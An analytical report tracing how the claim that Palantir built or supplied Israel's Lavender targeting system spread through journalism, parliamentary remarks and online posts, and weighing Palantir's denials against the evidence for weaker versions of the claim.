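Palantir has an obvious interest in denying a part in Lavender, and no outsider has inspected its contracts or the software on Unit 8200's networks. But a false denial would be risky for a listed company whose engineers work alongside its customers, because many people could expose it. The Globes report that Unit 8200 had declined to hire the company is the closest to independent support for the denials. It supports them only up to January 2024, and the unit could have bought the software since.

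## How the claim formed in print and online

The journalist James Bamford cautiously linked Palantir to Lavender nine days after Abraham revealed the system. Later writers dropped the caution, and by the end of 2024 a mainstream Irish news site was presenting Lavender as a Palantir programme. Palantir issued its first detailed denial after the claim had been spreading for a year.

### From "the same category" to "Thiel's software"

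In *How US Intelligence and an American Company Feed Israel's Killing Machine*, an article for the American magazine The Nation, Bamford (2024) summarised Abraham's findings and conceded that Palantir "is not mentioned by name". He added that the AI systems in the investigation "appear to fit into the same category", presumably as Palantir's products. He was comparing the systems without claiming to know who supplied them. Bamford credits the army's targeting AI to Unit 8200's own data science centre.

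The rest of his article is less careful. He writes that Palantir supplied "the precise capabilities" that let Israel hit three World Central Kitchen aid vehicles that month, killing seven people. He gives no source and acknowledges that the company does not disclose operational details. After that passage, readers will probably take "the same category" to mean more than it does.

People who copied the Lavender passage kept the concession, but writers who retold the story in their own words tended to leave it out. The newspaper Iran Daily reprinted the passage the next day, including the concession, and Bella Caledonia's *Palantir’s Military Role in Israel and Britain* (2025) quotes the same words eighteen months later.

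The clearest example is MintPress News' *Peter Thiel*, a profile of Palantir's co-founder from the months before the November 2024 US election. MintPress begins its account of Lavender by saying that Palantir helps to "generate massive kill lists for the Israeli military". The next paragraph cites the +972 investigation and describes the system. Nothing in the investigation supports the sentence about Palantir, but the order of the paragraphs makes the investigation look like the source.

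MintPress then concedes, as Bamford did, that +972 did not name Palantir, but adds that the company is "widely assumed to be part of the Lavender project", without saying who assumes this. Bamford had instead given his own opinion that two kinds of software were alike.

MintPress cites as evidence the January partnership and the statement that Palantir has long provided "vast amounts of AI hardware and software". Bamford had used similar words for everything Israel received from its suppliers, and wrote that "some of it" came from Palantir. Both articles also use the same quotation from Karp about whether his younger self would have protested against him, so MintPress may have taken the phrase from Bamford and omitted "some of it".

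Two paragraphs after "widely assumed", MintPress describes the 20-second check, in which an officer confirmed only that the person "Thiel's software marked for execution" was male. This wording presents an assumption held by unnamed people as fact, although the paragraph in between is about Lavender's errors and has no new evidence about Palantir. Readers can easily miss the change because the sentence is about the officer. The writer may only have wanted another name for Lavender, but anyone who copies that sentence alone gets reading (a) without a hedge.

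### Later versions

In December 2024, an Irish party suspended Eoin Hayes, a newly elected member of parliament, for falsely claiming that he had sold his Palantir shares before he entered politics. Irish outlets had to explain the company to readers who had mostly never heard of it. The Journal's *Eoin Hayes made €199k from his Palantir shares* said that critics objected to the Israeli military's use of Palantir's AI systems "to select individual human targets for bombing in Gaza". It continued, "The programme is called Lavender", and credited +972 with revealing it. The article thus states at least reading (b) as fact and cites an investigation that does not name Palantir. The Irish Examiner's *What is Palantir?*, on the same affair, was more careful and described Palantir's technologies as "accused of being used to identify targets".

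The Journal's article carries no correction. No fact-checking organisation appears to have examined the claim, and no outlet appears to have corrected it.

People online cite the +972 investigation as proof of the claim. In March 2026, a user of the technology forum Hacker News asked what technical help Palantir was giving the Israeli military. Another user, nerfbatplz, replied that the company was "part of the IDF's kill chain" and linked to Abraham's article, which doesn't mention Palantir. Jamie's Substack post of 16 October 2026 relies on a long quotation about Lavender that doesn't mention the company either, and Jamie added Palantir's name in the subtitle. The post is an example of the fully formed claim, but it probably did little to spread it, since it had only 53 likes by early December.

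Some writers have gone back to a weaker version of the claim. OnePath Network's *The Algorithm of War* credits Lavender to Unit 8200, then argues that "even if Palantir did not build Lavender directly", the company's closeness to the Israeli military has "fueled suspicions" that its technology helped. This accurately describes the suspicions but gives no reason to think they are right.

British politicians have mostly made a different claim. In February 2026, the MP Jeremy Corbyn attacked Palantir's behaviour "on behalf of the Israeli Defence Forces in the destruction of Gaza", according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). In an April debate about Palantir's contract with the National Health Service, the MP Iqbal Mohamed said the January 2024 partnership meant "its advanced data systems are used to perpetuate a genocide", as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 16th April 2026*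 (2026) records. The agreement doesn't prove that particular use. Neither man mentioned Lavender in these remarks. The Green Party leader Zack Polanski also raised Palantir's work with the Israeli military in a viral video, and Mosley answered him point by point on X. City AM's *Palantir boss rebuts Polanski’s wild NHS claims* reports the exchange without mentioning Lavender. The politicians' claims are closest to reading (c), which has better support than the version that circulates online.

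### Palantir's answer to a stronger claim

In its letter of 21 April 2025, Palantir quoted Bamford's passage, including the concession that +972 had not named the company. It then wrote that "these claims assert" that Palantir was a developer of The Gospel and was involved with Lavender. In the quoted passage, Bamford doesn't mention The Gospel and says only that Lavender appears to be the same kind of system. In the other passage Palantir quoted at this point, the news site The Cradle accuses the Israeli army of using Palantir's tools in Gaza but names neither system.

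Palantir did the same a month later, when it answered Albanese's allegation about AIP by denying that it had developed The Gospel and Lavender.

The stronger claim was in print by then, and Palantir may have denied it simply because its staff met that version most often. But several of its critics never made the claim it firmly denied, and its answer to the broader charge has been vaguer. Palantir called Bamford's sentence about the aid vehicles "unsubstantiated and incorrect", and it wrote that its Titan system has no connection to its work in the region. Palantir does not say in either letter whether Israeli users choose targets with its software.

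### The Thiel and Karp clips

People who make the claim often point to two videos. In the first, from May 2024, a questioner at the Cambridge Union, a student debating society, asked Thiel about Lavender. Responsible Statecraft, an online foreign policy magazine, paraphrases the question as asking what he thought of the Israeli military's use of AI in the programme. Thiel stumbled for some time, then said, "I'm not on top of all the details of what's going on in Israel", and that his bias was "to defer to Israel". He added that the military "gets to decide what it wants to do" and was "broadly in the right". He refused to argue each point because the Middle East should not be "micromanaged from Cambridge".

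Thiel neither said nor denied that Palantir had built or supplied Lavender. Since he chairs the company, the lack of a denial is slightly surprising if he knew it had no part. But the question, as paraphrased, asked for his opinion of the programme, not who made it. He may also not have known, or may have wanted to avoid discussing a military customer in public. Responsible Statecraft, which is harsh about his performance, still writes that it is "not clear" whether Palantir was involved in the technology.

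MintPress starts its quotation at "My bias is to defer to Israel", leaving out Thiel's statement that he didn't know the details. The cut makes him sound more like an informed man defending his own product. The Journal keeps the statement, but only after telling readers that Lavender is Palantir's.

The second video shows Karp at the Hill and Valley Forum on 30 April 2025. According to Israel Hayom's *Palantir's Alex Karp shuts down pro-Palestinian heckler in resurfaced clip*, a woman accused him of getting "wealthy off of killing Palestinians" and said that Palantir's technology was killing her family. When she shouted, "Your AI and your technology from Palantir kills Palestinians", Karp answered, "Mostly terrorists. That's true." The clip spread widely on X about four months later.

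AFSC treats this reply as a public admission that Palantir is involved in killing Palestinians. That is a fair reading of the words, though Karp was being shouted at and may have been trying to come up with a retort. The reply supports reading (c) more than anything Thiel said does. But in Israel Hayom's report of the exchange, neither Karp nor the heckler mentioned Lavender, and Karp didn't say which product he meant or who was using it. His reply is consistent with a letter from nine days earlier, in which Palantir denied any part in Lavender but said it was proud of its other work for the Israeli military.

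### How far each inference goes

Methven explains that people link Palantir with Lavender because Lavender finds patterns in phone records and location histories, and Palantir has built its brand on finding patterns. AFSC describes two closer parallels. One is a policing tool that looks for people whose routines and associations resemble those of people linked to crime or gangs, much as Lavender scores people by their resemblance to known militants. Palantir denies ever having supported predictive policing. The other is ELITE, an app that Palantir designed for US immigration officers in September 2025. It maps potential deportation targets, shows a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address.

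These products suggest that Palantir could have built something like Lavender. But Unit 8200 could have too, and according to Goodfriend, the Israeli military was already assigning scores to Palestinians in the 2010s. The products' resemblance to Lavender therefore doesn't show which of the two built it. Globes' report that military intelligence had declined Palantir's services makes Unit 8200 the more likely builder.

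Palantir announced the partnership on 12 January 2024, 82 days before Abraham's investigation of Lavender came out. The army was already using Lavender before the partnership, but readers learned of the partnership first, so it was natural to suppose that it had led to Lavender. The partnership shows only that Palantir was supplying the defence ministry during the war.

Al Jazeera's *Blood tech*, from March 2026, cites Open Intel, a platform that tracks companies' involvement in Gaza, for the claim that Palantir has actively recruited veterans of Unit 8200. This is weak evidence that Palantir has a role in Lavender, because such a role would require its software or engineers to go to the unit, and hiring moves people the other way. Veterans might help Palantir sell to their former colleagues. The hiring would be stronger evidence if a veteran had worked on Lavender and later returned to the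 project on Palantir's behalf, but Al Jazeera gives no such case.

Al Jazeera also writes that Palantir combines intercepted communications with other data to compile "kill lists" for the Israeli military. It quotes no document or witness for this. It doesn't name Lavender, but readers who know about the system could easily recognise it in the description.

**Confusion with Maven.** Palantir runs Maven, a well-known AI targeting system that belongs to the US military. Thorpe (2026), in *Military-grade AI*, an article for the Australian group Digital Rights Watch, writes that Israel has used Maven to find its targets in Gaza. Her section on Lavender doesn't mention Palantir and names Microsoft, Amazon and Google as providing technical support. OECD's *Palantir AI Systems Enable Surveillance and Military Harm in US and Gaza* (2025) also says the Israeli military has used Gotham and Maven for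 targeting in Gaza. That text is AI-generated and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's views, but readers who see only the OECD's name may give it too much weight.

The mistake is understandable because AFSC reports that the US military used Maven to help protect Israel from Iranian missiles in October 2024 and June 2025, and in 2026 the United States and Israel both attacked Iran with AI support. A 2026 news analysis on the aggregator Newswav distinguishes the two systems. It also cites insiders as saying that Palantir has no part in Israeli targeting in Iran and "was not involved in the conflict in Gaza". The claim about Gaza is too broad if it means any involvement at all, given what Sankar told investors and what Steinberger wrote about hostage raids. If the insiders meant only targeting, their statement counts against reading (c), but the analysis does not name them.

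Palantir's denials don't mention Where's Daddy?, so they don't rule out AFSC's argument that Palantir might power it. The same is true of any other Israeli system the denials leave out, such as Unit 8200's language model for intercepted Arabic conversations. The omission is weak evidence of Palantir's involvement because it isn't very surprising. Bamford's article, which Palantir was answering, describes software that told the army when a man was at home but never names it.

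If AFSC's suspicion is correct, reading (c) is true, and Palantir helped find people whom Lavender had marked. Critics might reasonably consider that as bad as building Lavender, but it would not mean that Palantir built it. AFSC, one of Palantir's most thorough critics, doesn't claim that it did. Palantir could settle the point by addressing it in its next denial.

### The best case for suspicion

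A stronger argument than any of these starts from Palantir's work for other armies and how little it discloses about Israel. Karp has said that the company is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Bruno Maçães, a former Portuguese official who toured its London headquarters, reported that in Ukraine no more than two or three minutes pass between the software detecting a target and the strike, a process that might once have taken six hours. Thorpe writes that Australia's Department of Defence confirmed to a senator that it uses Palantir products to "select targets on the battlefield". By AFSC's account, Karp said in February 2026 that "our weapons software is in every combat situation I'm aware of", which, taken literally, includes Gaza.

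Palantir also supplied the Israeli military with command and control tools during a war. It would be somewhat surprising if an army under pressure to find more targets had used them only for logistics. Outsiders can't check how the army used them, because the contract is secret. Karp has told investors that he is proud of Palantir's role "especially in places we can't talk about", a remark Mohamed read out in parliament.

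This argument makes reading (c) more likely than not. It supports reading (b) less, partly because Palantir's software in Ukraine analyses satellite images, drone footage and reports from the ground to show commanders their options, while Lavender rates almost every resident of a territory from surveillance records. It barely supports reading (a), since Unit 8200 had described a tool for scoring people eleven months before the partnership. Secrecy might explain why no proof of a Palantir role in Lavender has come out, but there would be just as little proof if Palantir had no role.
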